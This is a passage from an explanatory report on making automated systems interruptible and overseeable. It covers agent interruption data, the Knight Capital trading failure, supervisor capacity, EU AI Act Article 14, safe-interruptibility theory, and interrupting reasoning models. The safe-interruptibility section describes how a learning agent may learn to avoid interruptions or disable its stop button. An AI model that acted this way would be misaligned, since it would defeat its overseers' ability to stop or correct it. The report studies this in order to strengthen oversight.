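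The experienced user interrupts almost twice as often but catches half the share of faults, because she gives the agent harder work. Anthropic mentions harder tasks as a possible reason for the increase. Another possible reason is that the product's default settings at the time made new users approve each action. Someone who can refuse a command at the prompt has less need to interrupt, so part of the increase may only reflect a change in how people object. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start.

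Many interruptions have little to do with faults. In Anthropic's sample of 500,000, which its own model classified, 32 percent supplied missing technical context or corrections. Another 17 percent came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users already had enough help in 7 percent, wanted to take the next step themselves in another 7 percent, and had changed their minds about what they wanted in 5 percent.

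Users also correct agents without interrupting them. *SWE-chat* (2026), which examined a separate collection of real coding sessions, found that users interrupted the agent in 3.5 to 5.2 percent of turns but objected to the result after about 46 percent of their prompts. Someone who waits for the agent to finish and then asks for corrections may be supervising as closely as someone who interrupts, at least when the work is easy to undo.

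Larger logs don't solve the problem of missed faults. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) identifies 16,118 cases of misalignment between developers and agents in 20,574 sessions. It defines these as breakdowns that show up when a developer corrects the agent or objects, so the count leaves out faults that nobody noticed.

To estimate how many faults a supervisor misses, someone has to check the cases where the supervisor didn't act. Suppose a team's developers interrupt 90 of 1,000 turns, 60 of them because of a real fault. A colleague then carefully checks 100 of the other 910 turns, chosen at random, and finds faults in five. That suggests the developers missed about 46 faults, so they caught 60 of roughly 106, or 57 percent. When real faults are rare, planting harmless ones, as Anthropic did, gives an answer sooner, provided that they are about as hard to spot as real ones.

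## Acting in time, on one process or many

A supervisor who notices a fault may still be too late to prevent the damage. Over-the-loop supervision works only if

time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act + time for the change to take effect < time until irreversible harm.

The analyst has plenty of time to act on the merged groups in the ten-hour clustering job, because nobody uses the result until the job ends. If a coding agent deletes the only copy of a file, she has almost no time to act. With a backup, she could reverse the deletion and would have days to notice it.

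A stop button that responds within a second is of limited use if the supervisor needs half an hour to work out what is wrong, or if a distributed system takes minutes to stop, because these delays add up.

Harm can also build up gradually, with no single moment at which it becomes irreversible. The deadline is then when the loss exceeds what the organisation can bear.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

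Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about 10 percent of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its programs, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. On 1 August 2012 it sent millions of orders that nobody wanted. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains how. (The SEC, the Securities and Exchange Commission, regulates US stock markets. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.)

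In late July, Knight installed new code on the servers that ran SMARS, but a technician missed one of the eight, and nobody checked the work. The missed server still contained Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had relied on a counter to stop it when a customer's order was complete, but Knight had moved the counter in 2005 without testing Power Peg again. The new code reused the flag that had switched Power Peg on. When orders with this flag reached the missed server, it began sending out smaller orders and didn't stop when the customer's order was complete.

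SMARS made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders within about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It lost over $460 million on these positions, or about $10 million for each minute of trading.

The time condition failed at several steps.

| Step | What happened |
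|---|---|
| Notice | From 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. |
| Understand | Senior staff saw a large position building up in one account at the opening, but the account mixed positions from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where it came from. |
| Decide | Knight had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. |
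| Act | Staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated Power Peg on those servers too. |

The first e-mail arrived 89 minutes before the market opened, which was nearly twice as long as the trading lasted. That was probably enough time to find the missing code, but Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and its staff generally didn't read them.

After the opening, staff noticed the problem quickly, but their main monitoring tool did little to help them understand it. It gave no automatic alerts and didn't display account limits, so people had to know them by heart. When trading was heavy, it also fell behind and showed inaccurate figures. The account involved had a limit of $2 million. At an even rate, the unwanted positions would have grown by about $2.5 million a second and passed that limit within the first second.

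The staff tried to fix the problem by undoing the latest change, which is a reasonable first response to many software faults. But the old version contained the fault, so this made things worse. They had the power to change the running system, but they used it before they understood the cause.

### Stopping before understanding

Knight's staff didn't need to know the cause to disconnect SMARS. Suppose that disconnecting it needlessly would have cost $1 million in lost business (an invented figure), that a real fault cost $10 million a minute, and that finding the cause would take five minutes. Waiting for a diagnosis would cost $50 million if the fault was real, so disconnecting first is better if the chance of a real fault is above 1 in 51, or about 2 percent. When a broker sees billions of dollars of unexplained positions, the chance is well above that.

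An organisation can do this calculation in advance and write the result as a rule, such as "disconnect if an account exceeds ten times its limit and nobody can explain it within a minute". The supervisor then has much less to understand and decide while the losses grow. A program can also apply the rule by itself. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some of one trading group's strategies, but it hadn't linked the overloaded account to anything that could block orders.

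An automatic limit also has drawbacks. If Knight had set it too low, SMARS would have stopped on busy but normal days, and staff might have raised the limit or switched it off. Stopping also doesn't undo earlier trades. Even if someone had disconnected SMARS after five minutes, Knight would still have had to sell shares it didn't want and buy back those it had sold.

Knight had received a different kind of warning the previous October, when one of its trading desks used leftover test data to quote prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. The company fixed that problem but didn't ask whether other systems could also send faulty orders. It later agreed to pay $12 million over the SMARS failure. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under the rule on brokers' access to markets.

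### Why a watcher is slow to take over

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why the person watching an automated process may be badly prepared to take it over. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then leave people to handle whatever couldn't be automated, usually the hardest cases. An operator who rarely controls the process by hand gradually loses the skill, but needs more skill than usual when something goes wrong, because the process is behaving strangely.

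She also needs to know what the process has been doing. Bainbridge noted that operators in process plants might come to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who responds to an alarm doesn't have that time. Automation can shorten the time available, because a controller may compensate for a growing fault until it no longer can, so the operator sees nothing unusual until the problem is severe. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

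Endsley and Kiris tested part of this argument in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). People made navigation decisions for a car journey with different amounts of help from an expert system:

1. They decided without help.
2. The system advised them and they decided.
3. The system proposed a decision and carried it out if they agreed.
4. The system carried out its decision unless they vetoed it.
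5. The system decided alone.

In this report's terms, people are in the loop at the third level and over the loop at the fourth. The system then failed, and they had to decide by themselves.

People with a poorer understanding of the situation took longer to decide after the failure. Under full automation, people still perceived the basic information but understood less of what it meant for their task. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the main cause was probably the change from actively processing information to passively receiving it. More control during normal operation reduced the loss. The experiment used a simple task and a short period of automation, so it can't show how much skill an operator loses over years.

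Research on automated driving has produced far more measurements of how long people need. In *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (2019), Zhang, de Winter and colleagues combined 129 studies of how quickly drivers responded when they had to take control. The average was about 2.7 seconds, but the averages for individual experimental conditions ranged from under a second to nearly 20. Drivers responded faster in urgent situations and if they had already practised a takeover, and more slowly if they were using a hand-held device.

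At 120 kilometres an hour, a car travels 90 metres in 2.7 seconds. The slowest responses matter more to a designer than the average, because allowing only for the average would leave many drivers without enough time. *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) reports that drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over when there was no emergency.

In *Transition to Manual* (2014), Merat, Jamson and colleagues found that drivers who had taken back the wheel still needed around 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily. In a simulator study, *"Take Over!" How Long Does It Take to Get the Driver Back into the Loop?* (2013), Gold, Damböck and colleagues gave drivers five or seven seconds' warning of an obstacle. Those with five seconds reacted faster but generally drove worse, so a supervisor's fast response is weak evidence that she had enough time.

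Most supervisors probably need much longer than drivers do. A driver has driven manually for years and can see the road as soon as she looks up. Knight's staff had to use a monitor that lagged behind the market to work out which of several systems was filling an account.

### One person with many processes

A process that needs attention only now and then leaves its supervisor free to watch others. Olsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, studied this problem for people who control several robots. They called the number of robots one person can handle the fan-out. Its usual formula is

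fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1.

Neglect time is how long a process can run before it needs attention, and interaction time is how long a person needs to restart it. Suppose a coding agent works for 20 minutes and then needs four minutes of a developer's time. While it works, she can attend to five others like it, so she can handle six agents.

The formula also shows why agents that work for longer don't necessarily let one person supervise more of them. If an agent runs for 40 minutes but produces twice as much to review, the interaction time rises to eight minutes and the fan-out is still 6. In the original case, if she also needs two minutes to remember what each agent was doing, each interaction takes six minutes and the fan-out falls from 6 to 4.3.

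Six is the maximum only if the agents finish in perfect rotation, one every four minutes. In practice, two may need her at once and then none for a while, and she can't save the idle minutes for the next rush. If the times vary randomly around the same averages of 20 and four minutes (following exponential distributions, in which short times are common and long ones rare) and agents wait their turn, standard queueing formulas give these results.

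| Agents | Share of time the developer is busy | Average wait before she responds | Requests that wait over ten minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32% | 0.7 minutes | 1% |
| 3 | 47% | 1.5 minutes | 4% |
| 4 | 60% | 2.6 minutes | 8% |
| 5 | 72% | 4.0 minutes | 13% |
| 6 | 81% | 5.7 minutes | 21% |

With six agents, the developer is idle for almost a fifth of her time, but about a fifth of the requests wait more than ten minutes. She may accept that if the agents merely pause until she responds. But if something will go irreversibly wrong ten minutes after a request, and she can tolerate missing one deadline in twenty, she can supervise only three agents. Even that estimate is optimistic, because it doesn't count the time she needs to deal with the request.

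The queue also leaves out agents that are in trouble but don't ask for help. An over-the-loop process may keep running with a fault that neither it nor the supervisor has detected. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, modelled one person controlling several drones and added three kinds of waiting to the fan-out formula: the time the operator needs to reorient herself, the time a drone spends in the queue, and the time it needs attention without her realising. The predicted number of drones she could control fell by up to 67 percent, mostly because of the third kind. Even when the drones were highly automated and she dealt only with exceptions, it fell by 36 percent, which would reduce a fan-out of six to about four.

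People's performance can also drop suddenly as they supervise more processes. In *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (2007), Cummings and Guerlain asked participants to redirect simulated missiles in flight while doing other tasks. Participants did about as well with 12 missiles as with 8, but clearly worse with 16. Their performance suffered once they were busy more than about 70 percent of the time. In the table above, the developer passes that level with five agents.

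These experiments used simulated vehicles, so their numbers don't establish limits for coding agents. A supervisor can see a drone's position at a glance but may have to find a coding agent's mistake in hundreds of lines of code. However, most coding mistakes can wait until she has finished with another agent.

Herrmann concentrates on occasional interventions partly because he expects the number of automated processes around each person to grow, for instance in smart homes, until nobody has time to control them all in detail. Occasional intervention works best when faults occur independently. If six agents receive the same faulty instruction and all need intervention at once, the last one waits 20 minutes while the developer deals with the other five. A control that pauses all six would remove most of this delay, and the developer could then examine one agent and apply the correction to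 the rest.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

Enough time is one requirement among several. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, asked when a person overseeing an AI system actually reduces risk. The group, which includes computer scientists, philosophers, psychologists and lawyers, proposed four conditions:

- **Causal power:** the person can change the system or its effects in a way that matters.
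- **Epistemic access:** she knows enough about the situation, including the risk and an action that would reduce it.
- **Self-control:** she can choose any available course of action and carry it out.
- **Fitting intentions:** she wants to reduce the risk and gives proper weight to other people's interests.

Their definition counts an oversight person as effective if and only if she meets all four conditions. She has no causal power if her stop button is broken. A person watching a fleet of driverless cars may lose self-control because the job is dull and her mind wanders. Someone who oversees a university's admissions software but dislikes certain applicants could use her position to treat them unfairly.

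The conditions explain much of what happened at Knight. Its staff could change the software on the servers, and the SEC's findings don't suggest that they were incapable of acting or wanted the losses to continue. They lacked epistemic access, because they didn't know where the orders came from or that removing the new code would make things worse. Clear instructions to disconnect might have fixed that problem, but a bigger stop button wouldn't have.

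According to Sterz and colleagues, time pressure can undermine the conditions. A person with a few seconds to react to a warning may not learn enough about it. If she has only a split second to override a decision, she may not manage to press the button, and then she also lacks causal power. A designer therefore has to check that the conditions hold at the same time, before the deadline. An operator who has a working stop button only during the first minute and understands the fault after an hour meets each condition at some point but can't prevent the harm.

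The definition leaves open how much knowledge or power is "sufficient". Sterz and colleagues defend this vagueness, arguing that a factory robot and an admissions program need different kinds of oversight and that effectiveness comes in degrees. The vagueness is reasonable for a general definition, but somebody still has to set a standard for each case. They haven't tested the conditions, and they note that the links between particular working conditions and effectiveness need considerable empirical research.

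*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) builds on the four conditions with ideas from workshops and research on job design. It suggests that motivating and satisfying work could make people more likely to have fitting intentions, though it acknowledges that designers may be unable to stop someone with bad intentions. Better job design might also reduce boredom, which changing the stop button will not do.

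### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union legally requires human oversight of AI systems that it classifies as high-risk. *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, requires the provider (usually the developer) to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively during use. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must receive it in a form that gives the people overseeing the system certain abilities, which the table compares with the four conditions.

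| Condition | What Article 14 requires |
|---|---|
| Causal power | People can decide not to use the system, override or reverse its output, intervene in its operation, or stop it |
| Epistemic access | They can understand its capacities and limits, monitor it for faults, and interpret its output correctly |
| Self-control | Little directly, though they should remain aware that people tend to rely too much on automated output |
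| Fitting intentions | No direct equivalent |

Sterz and colleagues reach a similar result, though they think the power to override and stop a system also reflects self-control. They add that the Act's penalties give people an incentive to do their duty. They criticise Article 14 for mixing concrete demands, such as a stop button, with vague ones, such as understanding the system's limits. The article also requires an understanding of the system's output without mentioning its input. A radiologist, for instance, may need to know that a scan was blurred before she can judge the software's output.

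The stop function has to let the system "come to a halt in a safe state", which is a stricter requirement than cutting the power. A driverless car stopped in the fast lane, for example, is not in a safe state. For a program that moves money between two accounts, a safe state would be one where both halves of a transfer have happened or neither has, much like a safe point in the earlier sections.

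Article 14 also allows a person to intervene in the system's operation instead of stopping it. A provider could therefore satisfy this part of the law by letting the operator slow the process down or change a setting. The article doesn't require such a change to take less work than a restart, so a system could comply without being interruptible in this report's sense.

Article 14 sets no time limit for any of this. It requires measures that match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use, and one could argue that a stop function that works too late doesn't allow effective oversight. The Act's preamble comes closer to addressing timing. In a passage reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, it calls for mechanisms that help a person decide "if, when and how to intervene". But a preamble doesn't create duties of its own, and Article 14 doesn't require providers to measure how much time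 a person needs.

The law requires people in the loop for one kind of system, software that identifies someone remotely from biometric data such as a face. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have confirmed it separately. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

These duties don't apply yet. The EU postponed them with the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026. According to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws. The amendments seem to have left the wording of Article 14 unchanged.

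The amendments may narrow the reach of Article 14, however. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, includes a new provision that allows the European Commission to limit requirements such as Article 14 for some products. The Commission may do so only where other EU law protects people at least as well and the overall level of protection doesn't fall. The Omnibus also moved machinery into a group of products to which Article 14 doesn't apply directly. The Commission has to add separate safety rules for these machines, and those rules may still require a factory robot to have a stop function.

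### Responsibility without the means to act

The legal scholar and computer scientist Ben Green doubts that duties of this kind protect people. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 policies and argued that most people can't perform the oversight the policies expect. They follow wrong advice, override good advice, and don't reliably improve on the algorithm alone. Requiring oversight can then do harm, because it makes a faulty system look safe and lets a government use it. When something goes wrong, the blame moves from the officials who bought the system and the company that built it to the employee who was supposed to catch the error.

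The time condition illustrates his point. Suppose a benefits office gives each employee 200 automated decisions to check in an eight-hour day. That allows 2.4 minutes for each, but a proper check takes 15, so an employee could properly check only 32 of them, or 16 percent. The office can truthfully say that a human reviews every decision and has the power to reverse it. If one of the other 168 decisions wrongly cuts off somebody's income, the employee will be on record as having approved it.

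Sterz and colleagues give a partial answer. They hold that a person is morally responsible for reducing a risk only if she has causal power, epistemic access and self-control. The employee lacked the time to learn what was wrong with most of the files, so she wasn't morally responsible for those errors, and blaming her for them would be unfair. The office may well be responsible, since it set her workload. But Sterz and colleagues caution that their concept of responsibility isn't a model for the law, and an employer can still discipline someone who did nothing morally wrong.

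The threat of blame may change how the employee works. Sterz and colleagues expect people to pay more attention when they have to justify their conduct, but note that someone who must file a report after every override may stop overriding. She would then approve doubtful decisions because approval requires no explanation. An office could avoid this by also asking for reasons for a random sample of approvals.

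The AI Act addresses some of Green's criticism by giving duties to organisations as well as to individuals. The provider has to build the means of oversight into the system or specify what the deployer must add. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to choose people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. An office that allows 2.4 minutes for a 15-minute check would have trouble showing that it supports its staff. *Exploring Article 14 of the EU AI Proposal* (2022) examined the earlier draft of the law against problems in public services and argued that it paid little attention to what overseers are responsible for.

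Defenders of oversight also point to cases where it works. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), which Sterz and colleagues cite, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied a child-welfare hotline whose software sometimes displayed a wrong risk score. Staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong. They had other information about each case, which they could use to recognise the error. This shows that people can correct an algorithm under suitable conditions, but it doesn't justify a policy that requires oversight without providing those conditions.

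Green proposes that a public agency should first have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that people can oversee it as planned. The public would then have a chance to review the case. He doesn't want to remove people from all decisions. Sterz and colleagues agree that caution is needed but warn against rejecting human oversight before it is clear what makes it effective. An agency could use the four conditions to decide what evidence it needs to collect, which brings the two positions closer together.

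For supervision over the loop, much of that evidence could come from drills. An organisation could plant a harmless fault at an unannounced time and measure how long it takes for the correction to take effect. The supervisor should be watching her usual number of other processes, since a test with a single process would underestimate the delay. If her team meets the deadline in all of 20 drills, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14 percent (the upper limit of a one-sided 95 percent confidence interval). That would be good enough for a clustering job, but a broker that can lose $10 million a minute would need many more drills or an automatic limit that works without human action.

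## What an interruption does to a system that learns or reasons

A clustering job responds to every correction in the same way. But a system that learns from experience may also learn from being stopped, and then behave differently even when nobody is stopping it. A language model interrupted partway through a problem may also handle the new instruction badly.

### The robot that stays indoors

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and learns which actions bring the most reward in the long run. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), describe a warehouse robot that learns this way. It receives a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying a box in from outside, the more important job. But it rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, and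 the robot receives no reward.

If the robot can't tell in advance whether someone will stop it, its outside jobs earn an average of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. Sorting earns 0.6, so the robot learns to stay inside even on dry days. The person only meant to get it out of the rain, but the robot learns from the interruptions as if they were part of the task.

Worse, an agent that expects a large reward from something people keep stopping may learn through the same mechanism to prevent the interruptions, for example by disabling the stop button. Armstrong had earlier proposed giving an agent a compensating reward when someone interrupts it. He and Orseau instead looked for learning rules that interruptions don't distort.

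### Safe interruptibility

Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary replacement of the agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses actions. To the learning rule, it then looks as if the agent had chosen those actions itself. An interruption scheme has three parts:

- **I** determines from events so far whether an interruption should begin, for instance because the robot is close to a cliff or an operator has sent a signal.
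- **The interruption policy** determines what the agent does while interrupted, such as stepping back from the edge.
- **θ** is a number between 0 and 1 that limits how often the agent obeys. At step t, an interruption begins with probability θₜ × I.

The scheme needs θ, the probability that the agent obeys a stop signal, because an agent that always stops at the same place never learns what would have happened next. Early in training, the agent therefore ignores some stop signals, but θ must rise to 1 as training continues.

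An agent is safely interruptible if, for every choice of I and interruption policy, there is a suitable θ for which

value of the best policy − value of the learned policy → 0

as training continues. Both values start from the situations that the interrupted agent actually reaches, and both assume that nobody will interrupt it again. (In a weaker version, only the average gap over time has to shrink to zero.) A safely interruptible warehouse robot would therefore keep going outside, because that is the better choice if nobody stops it.

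### Why Q-learning passes and Sarsa fails

A two-state example shows how an agent can fail this test. In the first state, the agent can take a cautious action, which earns 0.9 and keeps it there, or a bold action, which earns 1 and moves it to the second state. There it can earn 1 again, but an interruption forces it to take an action that earns 0. Each reward counts half as much as the one before, so an endless series of 1s is worth 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2, and an endless series of 0.9s is worth 1.8.

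Without interruptions, the bold action is better. If an interruption occurs on half of the visits to the second state, the first reward is still 1. The second reward averages 0.5 and is discounted by half, so it adds 0.25, and all later rewards add at most 0.5. The total is at most 1.75, less than the cautious action's 1.8. An agent that learns the value of its interrupted behaviour will therefore settle on the cautious action and stop visiting the only state where anyone can interrupt it.

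Whether an agent learns this depends on a small detail of its learning rule. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard methods, both keep a table of estimates Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s. After each step, they move the estimate for that step towards

reward + γ × value of the next state,

where γ is the discount for later rewards, 0.5 in this case. As the value of the next state, Q-learning uses the highest estimate among the actions available there, whatever the agent then does. Sarsa uses the estimate for the action that the agent really takes next, even if an interruption forced it.

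Suppose both methods have already learned the correct values for the task without interruptions. In the second state, these are 2 for the action that earns 1, and 1 for the action that earns 0 (the agent can go back to earning 1s afterwards). When the interruptions begin, the methods move their estimates for the first state towards these targets:

| | Q-learning | Sarsa |
|---|---|---|
| Bold action, no interruption follows | 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 | 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 |
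| Bold action, interruption follows | 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 | 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 |
| Bold action, average | 2 | 1.75 |
| Cautious action | 0.9 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.9 | 0.9 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.9 |

Q-learning still rates the bold action higher, but Sarsa comes to rate the cautious action higher and switches to it. Sarsa's estimate for that action later settles at 1.8, still above its estimate for the bold one.

Orseau and Armstrong correct this with a version called Safe-Sarsa, which updates its estimates with an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the action the interruption forced. In the second row of the table, it would normally use 2 instead of 1 and get the same target as Q-learning.

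The proofs for Q-learning and Safe-Sarsa require finitely many states that can all be reached from one another, bounded rewards, and learning steps that shrink at a suitable rate. The agent must also explore at random less and less over time, yet still try every action in every state infinitely often despite the interruptions. One schedule that works sets the probability of exploring to c/log t and θₜ to 1 − c′/log t, with constants c and c′ between 0 and 1.

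Orseau and Armstrong also proved that an idealised agent, one that learns to act well in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate, can meet the weaker version of the definition. The agent can't be built because no computer can carry out its calculations. They offer it as a counterexample to the claim that a sufficiently intelligent agent would necessarily resist being shut down.

### When several agents learn together

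An agent can also learn from interruptions to another agent. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) gives a hypothetical example of two self-driving cars on a narrow road, with Adam in the front car and Bob in the one behind. Both cars learn to arrive quickly, with a penalty for driving too close to the car ahead. Adam sometimes takes over and brakes, which slows both cars, but he doesn't dare to brake when Bob's car is right behind him. Bob's car therefore learns to follow too closely despite the small penalty. When it snows and Adam needs to brake, he is afraid to, even though his controls work.

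Orseau and Armstrong's definition compares an agent with the best policy. With several learning agents, the best policy for each depends on what the others do, so El Mhamdi and colleagues compare single learning steps instead. Under their definition, interruptions must not change the probability of any update, given the agents' current estimates, the state and the action. The agents must also still try every combination of actions in every state infinitely often.

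Q-learning meets these conditions if each agent sees what all the others do and learns a value for every combination of actions. This quickly becomes impractical because ten agents with five actions each have nearly ten million combinations.

Agents that keep track only of their own actions fail the test. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1 and earn a reward if their choices match. The second agent currently prefers 1 and chooses 0 in only 10 percent of rounds, as an experiment, so the first agent earns the reward 10 percent of the time when it chooses 0. If interruptions now force the second agent to choose 1 in 90 percent of rounds, that figure drops to 1 percent. The first agent cannot tell that interruptions caused the drop, so it learns that 0 has become a much worse choice.

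El Mhamdi and colleagues solve this by signaling every agent when someone interrupts any of them, so that they can all discard that step. Orseau and Armstrong warn that discarding experience can itself mislead an agent. Suppose a shortcut takes a robot onto ice in 20 percent of attempts, and a person takes control whenever that happens. If the robot discards those attempts entirely, it will learn that the shortcut is never icy. El Mhamdi and colleagues' method avoids this because it discards only the steps in which someone overrides an action, and in their model the decision to override never depends on how the action turns out. The robot would keep the record of reaching the ice and discard only what it did there under the person's control.

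El Mhamdi and colleagues prove their results but don't test them. A peer reviewer for the NeurIPS conference asked for experiments and thought discarding the steps was "overly strong". El Mhamdi and colleagues point out that interruptions can still favour one of several possible outcomes, because they make agents visit some states more often than others. They also leave open what happens when a neural network replaces the table of estimates, as it does in most practical systems.

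### What the guarantee leaves out

The obedience limit θ is awkward for a supervisor because, with the logarithmic schedule above and c′ = 1, the agent still ignores about 7 percent of stop signals after a million steps. A smaller constant would reduce this, but the agent would learn more slowly about the places where people stop it. El Mhamdi and colleagues note that such slow schedules allow for an operator who tries to interrupt at every step, and that θ could rise faster in practice. Even so, I would not want to rely on a stop button that is designed to fail some of the time during training, when a robot is most likely to make a mistake.

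The guarantee also concerns only what the agent learns in the long run, so it doesn't limit how long the robot may stay indoors before its estimates recover. And it gives the agent no reason to protect the stop button. A safely interruptible robot gains nothing by disabling the button, but it has no reason to avoid the button's cable if the shortest way to the boxes runs over it.

Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designer has chosen the right rewards, so the agent has nothing to learn from interruptions. This is sensible when the robot is interrupted because of rain, but it means that the robot goes out in every shower and somebody has to fetch it every time. Herrmann, by contrast, wants repeated interventions to count as evidence that a default setting is wrong. If people keep stopping a robot because it carries boxes too fast, its designer should change the rewards, since a safely interruptible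 robot won't slow down by itself.

Orseau and Armstrong leave two other problems open. One is whether all learning methods can be made safely interruptible, including policy search, which adjusts an agent's behaviour directly instead of estimating the value of each action. Most reinforcement learning for language models uses policy search. The other is how to handle scheduled interruptions, such as an hour of maintenance at 2 a.m. every night. An agent should prepare for these by finishing or securing its work, which it can't do if it acts as though nobody will ever interrupt it.

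### How the 2017 proposal describes this work

Graham and colleagues say that the warehouse robot inspired their research, but they misstate the problem it illustrates. According to them, Orseau and Armstrong feared human intervention would bias the agent towards what the analyst already believes to be optimal. That is close to Miettinen's objection to interactive data mining, which Graham and colleagues cite just before. In Orseau and Armstrong's example, the operator is right about the task, but the interruptions push the robot towards behaviour the operator doesn't want.

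Similarly, they explain that rain makes human interruption necessary in the example, but they don't mention that the robot may learn to stay inside because of the interruptions.

Interruptions also have different purposes in the two papers. An analyst who raises k during a clustering job wants the final grouping to change, whereas safe interruptibility requires that interruptions not affect what the agent finally learns. A designer therefore has to know which interventions are corrections the system should learn from and which are temporary measures it shouldn't learn from, and a stop button alone doesn't distinguish them.

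### Interrupting a model while it reasons

Language models normally don't learn while they answer a question, so an interruption can't teach them to avoid the next one, but it can still spoil the current answer. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (Wu, Miroyan and colleagues, 2026) studies models that write out their reasoning, called a trace, before giving a final answer.

In ordinary use, a model M turns a question q into a trace r and an answer a:

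M(q) → (r, a).

The researchers first let the model finish, to find out how long its trace was. Then they cut the trace after a fraction X, inserted an interruption i and let the model continue from there:

M(q, first part of r, i) → (rest of the trace, new answer).

They did this after 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 percent of the trace, and measured how often the new answer was correct and how much text the model produced after the interruption. They used three kinds of interruption:

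- A hard stop ends the reasoning and requires an answer.
- A speed-up request asks for an answer as soon as possible but lets the reasoning continue.
- An update changes the problem.

The problems came from GSM8K and MATH-500 (school and competition mathematics), the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME (a much harder mathematics competition), and LiveCodeBench (programming tasks). The main results are for Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Magistral-Small-1.2. Wu and colleagues also tested larger and smaller versions of the first two, two models from the DeepSeek-R1 family, and Nemotron-3-Nano.

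All of these are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Companies that sell access to closed models don't let users edit the reasoning while it is in progress, so the researchers instead switched off GPT-5.4-Mini's internal reasoning and had it write its reasoning in the answer. It showed all the failures described below, but it performed far below its normal level, so the test is weak evidence of how newer closed models respond to a real interruption.

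### Hard stops and requests to hurry

The models behaved almost like anytime algorithms after a hard stop, generally giving more accurate answers the later they were stopped. But Magistral sometimes did slightly better when stopped late than when left to finish.

But the models often didn't stop reasoning. On the harder problems, an early hard stop could make the final answer up to ten times as long as usual, because the model continued its reasoning in the answer. Wu and colleagues call this reasoning leakage. In programming tasks, the reasoning appeared in code comments. One program contains dozens of lines of comments in which the model tries a condition, finds that it fails on the sample input, and tries another.

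If a model writes a longer answer after its reasoning is interrupted, the extra length can use up most of the time that the interruption should have saved. Suppose a model normally writes 10,000 tokens (short pieces of text) of reasoning and a 500-token answer, for a total of 10,500. If someone stops the reasoning after 3,000 tokens and the answer stays the same length, the total falls by two thirds, to 3,500. If the answer grows to 5,000 tokens, the total is 8,000, a saving of only about a quarter.

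Speed-up requests did little harm on easy problems, but accuracy on hard ones fell by up to 30 percent. The main cause was what Wu and colleagues call panic, in which a model stops reasoning almost immediately. They count a case as panic if the model uses less than 1 percent of its remaining space for text before stopping. A manual check of 50 cases matched this rule 90 percent of the time.

In one such case, the problem asked for the chance that a lottery player had won the grand prize, given that she had won some prize. GPT-OSS had already found that 115 draws win a prize and that one of them wins the grand prize, which was all it needed. When asked to hurry, it stopped reasoning and got the last division wrong, giving the chance as 1 in 105 instead of 1 in 115.

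Wu and colleagues attribute over 90 percent of the new errors to panic when the request came after 30 percent of the trace. Elsewhere they attribute up to 80 percent of the lost accuracy to it, without explaining how the two figures are related. On AIME problems, GPT-OSS-20B panicked in 31 percent of cases when the request came after 30 percent of the trace, but in only 5 percent when it came after 90 percent. The larger GPT-OSS-120B had a panic rate of 53 percent, compared with 31 percent for the 20B version.

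Shorter reasoning didn't help either. When Qwen3-8B reasoned in brief notes, its panic rate on AIME at the 30 percent point rose from 4 to 13 percent.

A late request to hurry can also be pointless because the models, when interrupted after 90 percent of the trace, sometimes wrote more in response than they would have written to finish normally. If a model is visibly nearly done, it is probably better to let it finish.

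### Updates to the problem

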